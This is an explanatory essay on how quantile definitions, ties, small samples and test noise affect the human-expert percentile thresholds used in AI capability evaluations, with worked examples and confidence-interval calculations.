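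Langford surveyed methods for calculating quartiles, the 25th and 75th percentiles. He found seven in elementary textbooks, five more in calculators and software, and at least six others in the literature. One textbook printed output from a calculator, Minitab and SAS, each of which used a different method. Langford uses an example from John Freund and Benjamin Perles to show why even small differences can matter. If a company gives bonuses to salespeople above the upper quartile and fires those below the lower one, both groups will care how it calculates the quartiles. A percentile threshold for a dangerous ability is the same kind of decision rule.

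### Why Hyndman and Fan recommended type 8

Hyndman and Fan wanted all software to use the same definition. They compared the nine definitions against six properties, two of which are forms of symmetry. For a sample without ties, it is easy to work out which definitions have these symmetries.

| Property | Types that have it |
|---|---|
| The quantile changes smoothly as *p* rises | 4 to 9 |
| At least np scores are at or below the quantile | 1 and 2 |
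| High and low percentiles mirror each other | 2 and 5 to 9 |
| The lowest score is above 0 percent and the highest below 100 (interpolating types only) | 5, 6, 8 and 9 |
| The 50th percentile is the usual median | 2 and 5 to 9 |

With a symmetric definition, a threshold, like a mid-rank, doesn't depend on whether the evaluator counts correct answers or errors. The 80th percentile of correct answers should match the 20th percentile of errors. For the twelve experts, type 7 gives 38 percent correct and 62 percent wrong, which agree. Type 4 gives 36 percent correct but 51 percent wrong, which is 49 percent correct, so counting errors moves the threshold by 13 points. Under type 3, it moves by 15 points, from 40 percent correct to 55.

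Types 1, 3 and 4 also give the median of the twelve scores as 25, the sixth expert's score, instead of the conventional 27.5.

The remaining types, 5, 6, 8 and 9, have every property except the one about counting scores. No smooth formula that gives the usual median can have that property when the number of experts is even. The median of the twelve scores is 27.5, with six scores at or below it. For any *p* slightly above one half, *np* is slightly above 6, so the property requires at least seven scores at or below the quantile, which would have to jump from 27.5 to the seventh expert's 30.

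So the listed properties alone do not single out type 8. Hyndman and Fan chose it because it is also approximately median-unbiased, whatever the shape of the population. Type 9 needs a normal population to justify its constants, and type 5 has no comparable guarantee. Type 6 has a guarantee about the mean instead, which led to a separate dispute.

Their recommendation had little effect on defaults. Hyndman (2004), in *Suggestion for quantile.default()*, offered R's developers new code, written with Ivan Frohne, that could compute all nine types and used type 8 by default. He said he would accept type 7 if they cared about compatibility with older versions, and R kept type 7. When Python's developers discussed adding a quantile function, Peters (2018), in *Adding quantile to the statistics module*, quoted Hyndman's verdict from two years before. Hyndman wrote that the paper was "a complete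 failure" as an attempt to standardize the definition. No major package used type 8 by default, and several had responded to the paper by adding all nine types as options. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, documents eleven. The two it adds would put the 80th percentile of the twelve experts at 42.4 and 43.1, close to the values from types 8 and 9.

### The dispute over k/(n + 1)

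Makkonen and Pajari (2014), in *Defining Sample Quantiles by the True Rank Probability*, argue that comparing the definitions' properties is irrelevant because the right percentage for each order statistic is known exactly. If a thirteenth expert from the same population takes the test, they are equally likely to finish in any of the thirteen places, so the chance that they score no higher than the tenth-lowest of the twelve existing scores is 10/13. In general, the chance of scoring no higher than the kth-lowest of n scores is k/(n + 1), which is type 6. Makkonen and Pajari reach the same result by integrating over the beta distribution.

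They argue that k/(n + 1) needs no estimation because it is exact, just as one half is the exact probability of heads. Other formulas have their most serious errors at the top of the sample. If an evaluator uses k/n, the highest of twelve scores gets 100 percent, which implies that another expert has no chance of beating it, when the real chance is 1 in 13.

The dispute began among engineers, who need to know how strong a wind or how high a flood to expect once in fifty or a hundred years. They used to plot sorted measurements on special graph paper, draw a straight line through the points and extend it. The percentage at which they plotted each measurement is called its plotting position, and the formulas for types 5, 6, 8 and 9 were either proposed for calculating it or match formulas that were. Makkonen argued in earlier papers that using anything but k/(n + 1) made extreme weather look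 rarer than it is, and that building codes needed revision. N. Cook replied in *Comments on "Plotting Positions in Extreme Value Analysis"* that formulas fitted to the type of distribution had improved accuracy over half a century and that the codes did not need to change. Makkonen held to his position in *Reply to Comments on "Plotting positions in extreme value analysis"*.

Simulations have not settled the matter, because the two sides judge them by different criteria. In *Plotting positions close to the exact unbiased solution*, Erto and Lepore (2014) drew 10,000 samples at each of three sizes (5, 10 and 30 values), fitted lines using thirteen formulas, and measured how far the fitted distributions were from the true ones. The type 6 formula, k/(n + 1), did worst at every sample size. For samples of ten from a normal population, its average error on their combined index was 0.101, compared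 with 0.072 for type 5, 0.060 for type 8 and 0.057 for type 9. For a skewed population, the figures were 0.217 for type 6 and between 0.129 and 0.143 for the other three.

Makkonen and Pajari reject that kind of test because the average of a curved function is not the function of the average, so parameters averaged over thousands of fitted lines need not match the true ones. They prefer to fit a line to one sample, draw one more value, record which of n + 1 equal bins the fitted line puts it in, and repeat. A good method should fill the bins evenly. In 50,000 rounds with samples of two, k/(n + 1) filled them almost evenly and a rival formula did not. In the same simulation, however, the rival's average estimate of the standard deviation was 1.89, closer to the true value of 2 than the 2.79 from k/(n + 1). Pajari, Tikanmäki and Makkonen later defended the bins as a better criterion than bias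 in *Probabilistic evaluation of quantile estimators*. In *Discussion on "Plotting positions for fitting distributions and extreme value analysis"*, Makkonen, Pajari and Tikanmäki used simulations to answer another paper that had favored distribution-dependent formulas.

These simulations are only indirectly relevant to a threshold for models, since an evaluator with twelve scores normally interpolates between two of them rather than fitting a line to all twelve. Hosseini and Takemura (2014) give a more useful reply in *An objective look at obtaining the plotting positions for QQ-plots*. They accept that a new observation falls at or below the k-th smallest of n with probability k/(n + 1), but deny that this fixes the choice of formula, because the right percentage depends on how errors are penalized.

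They imagine two players who each guess what percentage of the population falls below the tenth of twelve scores, then pay each other once the true population is known. If the payment depends on squared error, the best guess is the mean of that percentage's distribution, as in type 6. If it depends on absolute error, or if the closer player wins a dollar, the best guess is the median, which type 8 approximates.

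They also consider a game that depends on a future observation, as Makkonen and Pajari's argument does. A player loses a dollar if the new value falls between the tenth score and that player's guess at where the tenth score lies in the population, but not in the opponent's gap. The median is again the best guess. So even someone who cares only about the next expert doesn't have to use type 6.

Analyse-it, which makes statistical software for laboratories, cites another criterion, root-mean-squared error (the square root of the average squared error). According to its documentation, a 2000 study by Linnet found that type 5 had the lowest.

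Makkonen and Pajari are right about the probability, but that doesn't make every other definition an error. Their formula gives the score that one more expert would beat one time in five, which is what some evaluators want to know. With 19 experts the result is exact, because 80 percent of 20 is 16 and the threshold is the sixteenth-lowest score. With 12 experts it is only approximate, because 80 percent of 13 is 10.4 and the accuracy of the interpolation depends on how scores are distributed between the tenth and eleventh experts. Type 8 is a better choice for an evaluator who wants an estimate of the population's 80th percentile that is equally likely to be too high or too low.

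They also state that type 6 has all of Hyndman and Fan's desired properties, but it fails the one about counting scores if that property is applied literally. At the 20th percentile of the twelve experts' scores, type 6 gives 18. Only two scores are at or below 18, which is fewer than np, or 2.4.

### When the choice changes the threshold

For any percentile above the 50th, the six interpolating positions are, from lowest to highest, types 4, 7, 5, 9, 8 and 6. Type 4 is at np and type 6 is at (n + 1)p, so they are *p* apart, which is less than one place in the sorted sample however many people take the test. At the 80th percentile, the gap is 0.8 of a place. Few packages use type 4 by default, and without it the largest gap is between types 7 and 6. That gap is 2p − 1, or 0.6 of a place at the 80th percentile and 0.5 at the 75th.

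The size of this difference in points depends on the gaps between neighboring scores. In the invented sample, the positions run from 9.6 to 10.4, and the tenth expert's score is 10 points above the ninth's and 15 points below the eleventh's. The lowest threshold is therefore 4 points below the tenth expert's score and the highest is 6 points above it, a difference of 10 points. If these three experts had scored 39, 40 and 41, the thresholds would differ by 0.8 of a point, which would matter to few readers.

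All nine definitions give a 60th percentile of 30, because the positions lie between 7 and 8 and the seventh and eighth experts both scored 30.

Large gaps between scores are most likely at the high percentiles of small groups, because few people score near the top. *Sample quantiles*, a SAS article by the company's statistician Rick Wicklin, finds that the nine definitions differ most in small data sets with wide gaps. For 100 evenly spread random values, the SAS and R defaults look almost identical on a graph.

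The samples in published safety evaluations lie between these cases. For the 57 people who took Anthropic's RNA design challenge, the interpolating positions at the 75th percentile run from 42.75 to 43.5, and type 7 gives exactly the 43rd score. For the 36 virologists in OpenAI's comparison, the positions at the 80th percentile run from 28.8 to 29.6. Type 7 and all three rounding types give the 29th score, so OpenAI could have used a real virologist's score as the threshold instead of rounding up from the 78th percentile. In both cases, outsiders would need the scores near the threshold to convert the difference in positions into points.

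With twelve experts, type 6 puts the 95th percentile at position 12.35, but there is no thirteenth score to interpolate toward. Some programs return the highest score, others report an error, and others extrapolate beyond the data. R returns 65 for type 6 and 59.5 for type 7. With any of the formulas, a percentile this high is a poor threshold for twelve people because it depends almost entirely on the top one or two scores.

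In most evaluations, the choice of formula is a smaller problem than sampling error, but an evaluator can easily remove the disagreement between formulas by naming one.

### Which formulas flag a model later

A higher threshold takes longer to reach. Suppose a developer's successive models score 37, 39, 42, 44 and 47 percent on the invented test. The first model flagged is the one scoring 37 under type 4, 39 under type 7, 42 under type 5, 44 under types 8 and 9, and 47 under type 6. For any percentile above the 50th, type 6 gives the highest threshold of the six definitions, or ties for it, so it never flags a model before the others do.

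Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the developer worries more about false alarms or missed warnings. If the population's scores are spread evenly between two limits, one more expert would beat the type 6 threshold 20 percent of the time, as "80th percentile" suggests. The figure is 21.5 percent for type 8, 24.6 percent for type 7 and 26.2 percent for type 4. Someone who wants few false alarms would therefore choose type 6. A safety evaluator usually has more to lose from a missed warning than from a false one, which is a reason to prefer a lower threshold.

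Choosing type 7 or type 4 is still a bad way to set a cautious threshold, because the extra caution depends on accidental gaps between two or three experts' scores. In the invented sample, type 7's threshold is 8 points lower than type 6's at the 80th percentile but the same at the 60th. A developer that wants an earlier warning can state a lower percentile instead. Under type 6, the 75th percentile of the twelve scores is 37.5, almost the same as type 7's 80th, and readers can see that the developer chose to be careful.

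The cautious choice reverses when the percentile describes a model's own harmful responses. For the 95th percentile of harm scores over 60 prompts, where a higher result is more alarming, type 7 uses position 57.05 and type 6 uses position 57.95. If the 57th score in ascending order is 40 and the 58th is 70, type 7 reports 41.5 and type 6 reports 68.5. Type 6 is now more cautious, as it is for the engineers, who build stronger when the estimated wind is higher. A developer that used type 6 throughout would be less likely to flag a model against human experts but more likely to report a high level of harm.

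## Tied and coarse scores

The nine quantile definitions disagree most where neighboring scores are far apart. On a pass/fail question, every attempt scores 0 or 1, so the gap between a failure and a pass is as wide as the scale allows. If 16 of 20 attempts fail, the 80th percentile falls exactly at the boundary between failures and passes, and the nine definitions give six different answers.

| Hyndman-Fan type | 80th percentile of 16 failures and 4 passes |
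|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.2 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.575 |
| 8 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.8 |

Langford's test for a quantile doesn't rule out any of them, because every number from 0 to 1 has at least 80 percent of the scores at or below it and at least 20 percent at or above it. All nine definitions give 0 if there is one fewer pass and 1 if there is one more.

### Where ties come from

A test of *m* pass/fail questions has only *m* + 1 possible scores. A ten-question test has eleven, so if twelve people take it, at least two must tie. The invented experts' scores are all multiples of five, as they would be on a test of 20 questions. Longer tests make ties rarer but don't prevent them. If each of twelve experts were equally likely to get any of 60 different scores, at least two would tie 69 percent of the time.

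A test's difficulty can also produce ties. Developers write safety tests near the limit of what experts can do, so several people may score zero. As models improve, several of them eventually get everything right. Partial credit spreads the scores out, but only if graders use the whole scale.

Ties matter most when an evaluator calculates a percentile for each question separately, since a single pass/fail question has only two possible scores.

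### What the interpolating formulas assume

The beta distribution behind types 6, 7 and 8 applies only if scores vary continuously, so that no two people tie. On a pass/fail question, the share of the population scoring below the k-th lowest score is 0 if that score is a failure, and the population's failure rate if it is a pass.

Makkonen and Pajari's exact probability, k/(n + 1), has the same limit. It gives a 1 in 21 chance that another attempt will score no higher than the lowest of 20. But the lowest score is a failure, and if about 80 percent of all attempts fail, the real chance is about 80 percent.

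*Mid-quantile regression for discrete responses* (2019) notes that when scores are discrete, ordinary sample quantiles may never converge to the population quantile, however large the sample. The problem arises when the chosen percentile falls at or near a step in the distribution. Suppose a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0, and exactly 20 percent of all possible attempts would pass. In samples of 20 attempts, the 80th percentile would be 0 about 41 percent of the time and 1 about 37 percent of the time. In the remaining 22 percent of samples, exactly four attempts would pass, and the result would depend on the quantile formula. In samples of 2,000, the result would still be split about evenly between 0 and 1. If the true pass rate were 25 percent, a large enough sample would almost always give 1.

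### AutumnBench's human reference

AutumnBench tests whether an AI system can learn how an unfamiliar environment works. It measures general ability rather than danger, but uses the same percentile as OpenAI's biology thresholds. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 small grid worlds that a person or model first explores without a goal. Each world has three tasks: picking the missing part of a scene from six options (masked-frame prediction), bringing the grid to a target state (planning), and spotting the moment when the rules change (change detection).

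The researchers recruited 517 people online and combined their results into a single "human" by taking the 80th percentile score on each problem over 20 attempts. They do not name a quantile formula. They chose a high percentile because crowdsourced scores vary with effort, and they wanted to represent an average person who takes the task seriously. That reasoning works well for finely graded scores. If 40 percent of participants try hard and all of them beat the rest, the 80th percentile is the median of those who tried hard.

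Masked-frame prediction and planning, however, are scored only 0 or 1, and the human reference on each is 1 whenever at least five of the 20 attempts succeed. If six of 20 attempts succeed on every task, the reference human scores 100 percent, while a model with the same success rate as the participants scores about 30 percent. If all 20 participants guessed among the six options, the reference would still be 1 in 23 percent of cases.

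The combined human is also a composite of different people on different problems, because the 2,580 attempts (20 at each of 129 problems) average about five per participant.

Change-detection tasks give partial credit. An answer scores 1 if it names the right moment or the one just before. Anything earlier scores 0, and later answers lose credit gradually. An answer that comes twice as late as the change gets 0.71, and even an extremely late one gets about 0.2. Because no answer can score between 0 and about 0.2, the human score of 0.15 that an appendix table lists for one change-detection task must come from interpolation or averaging.

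The same table gives human scores of 0.73 and 0.19 on two masked-frame tasks. None of the nine definitions can produce either number as the 80th percentile of 0s and 1s, however many attempts there were. The planning scores include 0.33 and 0.66, which look like averages of three results. The table's heading also calls its contents average scores, so the human column may not contain 80th percentiles. Readers cannot tell whether averages or 80th percentiles went into the overall human score of 90.2 percent, compared with 39.9 percent for the best model.

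Even a plausible value would be hard to interpret. On a pass/fail task, where each attempt scores 0 or 1, a human score of 0.8 could be a mean, in which case 16 of the 20 attempts passed and the task is easy for people. It could also be a type 6 80th percentile, which would mean that only four passed and the task is hard.

### Alternatives to interpolating across a tie

An alternative is to use Type 1 or Type 3, which return only observed scores. Both give 0 for the 16 failures and four passes. The evaluator still has to say whether a model must reach the threshold or exceed it. If the threshold is 0, every attempt reaches it, but only passes exceed it. With five human passes instead of four, the threshold rises to 1, which no model can exceed.

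An observed score also depends partly on the player's luck. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games that measures how few actions a player needs, and its original baseline was the second-best human result. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* found that this baseline was too strict, because one unlucky early choice could prevent a player from achieving the minimum number of actions, however well they played afterward.

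A different approach is to redefine the quantile so that it takes account of ties. According to *Quantile Based Variable Mining* (2011), the statistician Emanuel Parzen introduced the necessary tool, the mid-distribution function, in 1989. Let F(x) be the share of scores at or below x, and p(x) the share exactly equal to x. The mid-distribution function is

F_mid(x) = F(x) − 0.5p(x)

For a sample, this is the mid-rank rule for percentile ranks, so in the twelve-expert example the function at 30 is 62.5 percent.

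Ma, Genton and Parzen (2011), in *Asymptotic properties of sample quantiles of discrete distributions*, describe how to get a quantile from the mid-distribution function. The evaluator calculates the function at each distinct score, joins the points with straight lines and reads off the score at the chosen percentage. In the twelve-expert example, a score of 40 is at 79.2 percent and a score of 55 is at 87.5 percent, so the 80th percentile is a tenth of the way between them, at 41.5. Type 5 gives the same number, because the two methods differ only where scores tie. At the 75th percentile, the mid-distribution quantile is 37.5 and type 5 gives 35, because the mid-distribution method places the three experts who scored 30 at a single point, 62.5 percent.

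Ma and colleagues use the sample 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 as their motivating example. Its ordinary median is 0, and so is the median of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, which has twice as many 1s. The mid-distribution medians are 0.2 and 0.4, the proportions of 1s. Ma and colleagues proved that, in large samples from a discrete population, mid-distribution quantiles converge to a fixed value and vary around it following either a normal curve or two half-curves of different widths. Ordinary quantiles have no such guarantee. The paper's simulations agreed with the proof, but the discrete ones used 500 observations each, far more than the 12 or 20 in a typical human comparison.

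| Passes out of 20 | Pass rate | 80th percentile, type 7 | 80th percentile, mid-distribution | Median, mid-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 15% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 25% | 1 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 40% | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

The new quantile removes the sudden rise between three and five passes but creates another between zero passes and one, where the 80th percentile goes from 0 to 0.65. From there it equals the pass rate plus 0.6 until it reaches 1, so it adds no information to the pass rate. A reader who sees 0.65 would be unlikely to guess that 19 of 20 attempts failed. The median is more sensible, but only because it equals the pass rate.

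When at least 40 percent of attempts pass, the mid-distribution 80th percentile is 1, so it is the same for a task that half of people solve and one that nearly everybody solves. *A fractional order statistic towards defining a smooth quantile function* addresses this weakness with a different smooth quantile, whose main advantage is that it can tell discrete distributions apart at every percentile. For a pass/fail question, the pass rate is already enough to tell the distributions apart.

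Mid-distribution quantiles are more useful on a test with many possible scores and some ties, like the invented test. The evaluator still has to explain that the result estimates the population's mid-distribution quantile rather than its ordinary quantile.

Random tie-breaking keeps the ordinary formulas but adds a small random number to each score. The number is less than the gap between possible scores, so ties disappear and unequal scores stay in the same order. On the invented test, three experts tie with the model at 30 percent, and each could end up above or below it. The model's percentile rank is then equally likely to be 50, 58.3, 66.7 or 75. These average 62.5, which is its mid-rank, so an evaluator who wants a single figure can calculate the mid-rank directly and avoid a result that changes each time the program runs.

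The simplest alternative is to report the whole tied block, which places the model's 30 percent score between the 50th and 75th percentiles. On the pass/fail task, failures span the 0th to 80th percentiles and passes span the 80th to 100th. This range shows only how much of the scale the tie covers. It is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out the uncertainty from testing so few people.

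Reporting a percentile rank as a range is best when the tied block is large, because it requires no guess about who would have done better on a finer test, but a range doesn't supply a threshold. A developer that needs a single threshold can choose a percentile that isn't at the edge of a block, or state the threshold as a count of correct answers instead.

### Converting a score to a percentile and back

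With 16 failures (scored 0) and four passes (scored 1), a score with a percentile rank of 80 is often not the 80th percentile score. A pass scores higher than 16 of the 20 attempts, so its percentile rank is 80 under the strict rule. But the 80th percentile score is 0.2 under R's default formula and 0 under type 1. Under the inclusive rule, a failure also has a percentile rank of 80, because 16 of the 20 attempts scored at or below it.

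Finer scores have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the twelve-expert example, a score of 30 has a strict rank of 50 and an inclusive rank of 75. Type 7 converts the rank of 50 back to a score of 27.5 and the rank of 75 back to a score of 32.5.

Two pairs of rules do return the original score if someone in the sample got it. One is the inclusive rank with type 1, since type 1 returns the lowest score that at least the given percentage of people got or fell below. The other is the mid-rank with the mid-distribution quantile, because both use the same points. The first pair converts the score of 30 to a percentile rank of 75 and back, and the second converts it to 62.5 and back.

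A developer that publishes both a model's percentile rank and a percentile threshold should calculate them using definitions that are inverses of each other, or tell readers that the definitions are not inverses.

### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that many people get the lowest score. Suppose the four weakest of the twelve invented experts had all scored zero. The percentile rank of a model that also scores zero is then anywhere from 0 to 33.3, depending on the rule for ties. No rule can measure the model's ability, because the test does not separate it from a third of the experts. Percentiles well above the tied scores, such as the 80th, are unchanged, while the mean falls from 30.4 to 25. This gives those percentiles an advantage over means on hard tests.

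That advantage disappears when the block reaches the chosen percentile. Suppose instead that ten of the twelve experts score zero and the other two score 20 and 40 percent. The 80th percentile is 0 under types 1 to 4 and type 7, and between 2 and 8 percent under the others. A model that answers one of 20 questions correctly scores 5 percent, which exceeds the threshold under every definition except type 6. Describing that model as "above the 80th percentile of experts" would make one correct answer sound alarming. The evaluator should report that ten experts scored zero, give the other two scores and state how many questions the model answered correctly.

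METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used shares of this kind for RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended research engineering tasks. It collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts and found that 82 percent scored above zero and 24 percent matched or beat a strong reference solution, which readers can inspect. A model that scored zero would tie with about 13 of the 71 attempts, so its percentile rank could be anything from 0 to 18, depending on how ties are counted.

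A ceiling effect causes the same problem at the top of the scale. If 15 of 20 people pass a task, a model that passes beats five people and ties with 15. Its strict rank is 25, its mid-rank is 62.5, and its inclusive rank is 100, so the rule for ties determines whether the best possible result looks poor or outstanding. Reporting that the model passed, as did 15 of 20 people, avoids having to choose a rule.

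Capping scores on individual parts of a test can also create a ceiling. ARC Prize capped each level's score at 100 percent and found that players could beat the human baseline by a wide margin on all but one level and still score below 100 overall. For example, a player who would score 150, 150, 150, 150 and 80 percent on five levels without the cap averages 136. With the cap, that player averages 96, while a player who only matches the baseline on every level averages 100. The cap reverses the two players' order, and the order stays reversed in any percentile calculated from the capped scores.

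Percentile ranks against people also reach their maximum before raw scores do. The best of the twelve invented experts scored 65 percent, so models at 70, 85 and 100 percent all have a percentile rank of 100. That rank correctly indicates that each model beat all twelve experts, but it can't measure progress from one model to the next. The raw scores still distinguish these models. If all three scored 100 percent, only a harder test could show which is more capable.

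All the models can also tie at zero, as Warrier and colleagues found in 12 of AutumnBench's 43 environments. Ranking the models within any of those environments would produce only ties, but readers can see from the count of 12 how much of the benchmark was still too hard for every model.

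## Stating the uncertainty when the sample is small

A percentile rank or threshold calculated from twelve experts describes those twelve exactly, but evaluators usually want it to describe experts in general, and another twelve would have given a different number. A confidence interval shows how far off the number could plausibly be. If an evaluator repeated the sampling many times, a good method for 95 percent intervals would produce intervals that contain the population's true value about 95 percent of the time. The percentage a method actually achieves is called its coverage.

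### An interval for a percentile rank

The model that scored 45 percent on the invented test beat ten of the twelve experts. If the twelve are a random sample, each had the same chance of scoring below the model, equal to the share of all experts who would score below it. The standard intervals for a proportion then apply to the ten out of twelve. Recruited experts are seldom a random sample, though.

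When ten of twelve experts score below a model, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, gives a plausible range of 51.6 to 97.9 percent for the share of all experts who would score below it. If the true share were 51.6 percent, a sample of twelve would include ten or more such experts just 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 97.9 percent, ten or fewer would be equally rare. A model at the 83rd percentile of twelve experts could therefore be anywhere from about the 52nd to the 98th percentile of experts in general.

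Clopper-Pearson intervals have at least 95 percent coverage at any sample size, but they are often wider than necessary. The Jeffreys interval is usually narrower. This Bayesian method starts with a distribution of plausible values for the unknown share and updates it with the data. The starting distribution is a beta with both parameters equal to 0.5, which slightly favors shares near 0 and 100 percent over those in the middle. If *m* of *N* experts score below the model and nobody ties, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters *m* + 0.5 and *N* − *m* + 0.5, and the interval is its middle 95 percent. For ten of twelve experts, the parameters are 10.5 and 2.5, and the interval runs from 56.4 to 96.4.

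Both intervals include 80, so the data are not enough to tell whether the model is above the population's 80th percentile. If exactly 80 percent of all experts scored below the model, it would outscore ten or more experts in 56 percent of samples of twelve.

Comparing the model with more people narrows the interval, but slowly. A model that beat 47 of 57 people, nearly the same proportion as in the smaller sample, would have a Clopper-Pearson interval of about 70 to 91, a little less than half as wide as the smaller sample's. In Anthropic's RNA design challenge, Mythos 5.1 exceeded the 90th percentile of 57 participants on prediction. If it beat 52 of them, its interval is about 81 to 97. That is good evidence that the model is above the 75th percentile of such people, but not that it is above the 90th.

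A score that beats 28 of 36 virologists has a percentile interval of about 61 to 90, so OpenAI's rounding from the 78th percentile to the 80th was far smaller than the sampling error.

### How ties widen the interval

When several people tie with the person being ranked, the count to put into the formula is unclear. The neuropsychologist John Crawford and his colleagues worked out an interval for this situation because the short tests that psychologists give patients produce many ties. Like the mid-rank rule, the interval is based on the assumption that a finer test would separate the tied people.

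Suppose 50 people take a test, two score lower than a patient, and twelve tie with the patient. The mid-rank is (2 + 6)/50, or 16 percent. The interval takes four steps:

1. Count the people below (2), the people tied (12) and the whole sample (50).
2. List how many of the tied people the patient might outrank on a finer test. The answer could be any number from 0 to 12, and the method treats all thirteen possibilities as equally likely.
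3. For each possibility, write down the Jeffreys distribution. If the patient would outrank *j* of the tied people, its parameters are 2 + j + 0.5 and 48 − j + 0.5.
4. Average the thirteen distributions and take the middle 95 percent of the result.

The interval runs from 2.5 to 35.0. If eight people in a sample of the same size had scored lower and nobody had tied, the percentile rank would still be 16, but the interval would run from 7.9 to 27.9. The ties make the interval about 60% wider.

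In the twelve-expert example, a model that scores 30 percent outscores six experts and ties with three. Its mid-rank is 62.5, and the same method gives an interval of about 30 to 89. An evaluator who wants only the share of experts scoring strictly lower doesn't need the adjustment. That share is six of twelve, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 21 to 79 percent.

### An interval for a threshold

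Order statistics give an interval for a quantile without assuming a particular shape for the population's score distribution. Let *B* be the number of experts in the sample who score below the population's true 80th percentile. Each expert does so with probability 0.8, so for a sample of twelve, *B* has a binomial distribution with 12 trials. If *B* is 7, for example, the true 80th percentile lies between the seventh and eighth lowest scores.

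The interval from the seventh score to the twelfth misses in two cases. It is too high if *B* is 6 or less, which happens 1.9 percent of the time. It is too low if all twelve experts score below the true value, which happens 6.9 percent of the time. The interval therefore covers the true 80th percentile 91 percent of the time. (Ties can only raise that figure.)

For the invented experts, the interval runs from the seventh score, 30, to the twelfth, 65, so it is 35 points wide. The nine Hyndman-Fan definitions give thresholds between 36 and 46, a range of 10 points. A model that scores 42 percent is above the threshold under some definitions and below it under others. The small sample is a more serious problem, because twelve experts are too few to show whether the model's score is above or below the true value.

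Even the full range of the sample, from 10 to 65, covers the true 80th percentile only 93.1 percent of the time, so widening the interval does not bring its coverage to 95 percent. When all twelve experts fall below the true 80th percentile, the data provide no upper limit for it.

The bootstrap, a popular general method, hides this problem. The evaluator draws thousands of new samples of twelve from the original scores, with repeats allowed, calculates the 80th percentile of each, and reports the middle 95 percent of the results. With type 1 quantiles, the bootstrap interval for the invented experts is also 30 to 65. The software would label it a 95 percent interval, but it runs from the seventh score to the twelfth and has coverage of 91 percent. No resample can contain a score above 65, so the bootstrap cannot show how much higher the best experts outside the sample might score.

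The method works well with 57 people. For the 75th percentile, the benchmark in Anthropic's RNA challenge, the interval from the 37th score to the 50th has 95.4 percent coverage. It spans thirteen places in the sorted list, while the interpolating quantile formulas differ by at most three-quarters of a place. Readers could calculate the interval's width in points if Anthropic published just two more scores, the 37th and the 50th.

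The corresponding scores for TroubleshootingBench are the seventh and twelfth of OpenAI's twelve expert scores. Without them, nobody outside the company can put an interval around the 36.4 percent threshold.

### How many people a percentile needs

The highest score in a sample is below a population quantile only if every score in the sample is. Each person scores below the quantile at proportion *p* with probability *p*, so all *n* people do with probability p^n. The highest score is a 95 percent upper bound for the quantile if p^n is at most 0.05, which requires *n* to be at least log(0.05)/log(p). For the 80th percentile, this ratio is 13.4, so the sample needs at least 14 people.

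| Percentile | Smallest sample for a 95% upper bound | Chance that the highest of 12 falls short | Chance that the highest of 57 falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th | 11 | 3.2% | under 0.01% |
| 80th | 14 | 6.9% | under 0.01% |
| 90th | 29 | 28.2% | 0.2% |
| 95th | 59 | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| 99th | 299 | 88.6% | 56.4% |

A model's rank against twelve experts is not enough on its own to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the model is above the 80th percentile of experts, however high it scores. Even a model exactly at the 80th percentile would beat all twelve 6.9 percent of the time, so the baseline needs at least 14 experts. OpenAI's 19-person baseline for ProtocolQA Open-Ended is large enough, since such a model would beat all 19 only 1.4 percent of the time (0.8 to the power of 19).

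Meeting the minimum sample size guarantees only that an upper bound exists. With 14 people, that bound is the highest score, which depends entirely on one person and may be far above the quantile.

A safety evaluator may care more about the opposite claim, that a model is still below the threshold. A model exactly at the 80th percentile would beat six or fewer of twelve experts only 1.9 percent of the time, but seven or fewer 7.3 percent of the time. So with twelve experts, a developer can rule out the 80th percentile at 95 percent confidence only if the model beats six or fewer. A model that beats seven or more could be on either side of the threshold. A developer that puts the burden of proof on safety would treat all such models as having reached the threshold, while one that compares them with the sample's 80th percentile score would judge any that beat only seven or eight experts to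 be below it.

The same arithmetic applies to a model's own harmful responses. With 60 prompts, just above the minimum of 59, the highest harm score is a 95 percent upper confidence bound for the 95th percentile of harm. The same bound for the 99th percentile requires at least 299 prompts. Prompts cost much less than recruiting virologists, so a developer has less excuse for using too few. These bounds require the prompts to be independent draws from the use that the developer wants to describe.

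### Noise in the experts' scores

An expert's score on a short test is partly luck. Suppose every expert has the same 25 percent chance of answering each question correctly. On a 20-question test, about 79 percent of them would score 30 percent or less, and about 90 percent would score 35 percent or less. The 80th percentile score would therefore be 35 percent, ten points above every expert's actual ability.

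Testing more experts would not change the 35 percent figure, because it is already the 80th percentile for an unlimited number of experts. Only more questions, or repeated attempts at different questions, would lower it. With 156 questions, as in TroubleshootingBench, it would be about 28 percent, provided that each expert answered every question and the questions were unrelated.

Real experts differ in ability, and luck spreads their scores further. If their abilities are normally distributed with a mean of 30 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points, luck on a 20-question test raises the standard deviation of their scores to about 14 points. The 80th percentile is then 38.4 percent for ability but about 42 percent for observed scores. A developer that used the observed scores would set the threshold more than three points too high and flag an improving model later than it meant to.

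Test designers describe this problem using reliability, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between people, which is 0.5 in the example. An evaluator can estimate it from the experts' answers to individual questions, for instance by checking how well scores on one half of the test predict scores on the other. If abilities and luck both follow normal curves, multiplying the threshold's distance from the mean by the square root of the reliability removes the inflation. Here the distance shrinks from 11.9 points to 8.4, which gives the correct threshold of 38.4. With twelve experts, the reliability estimate would be rough, so reporting both the original and corrected thresholds would be more sensible than reporting only the corrected one.

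Whether to correct the threshold for luck depends on its purpose. If a developer wants to know whether a model does better than most experts do in one sitting, the uncorrected threshold is right because luck is part of human performance. If the developer wants to compare abilities, they should correct the experts' scores for luck, particularly if the model's score is an average of several runs.

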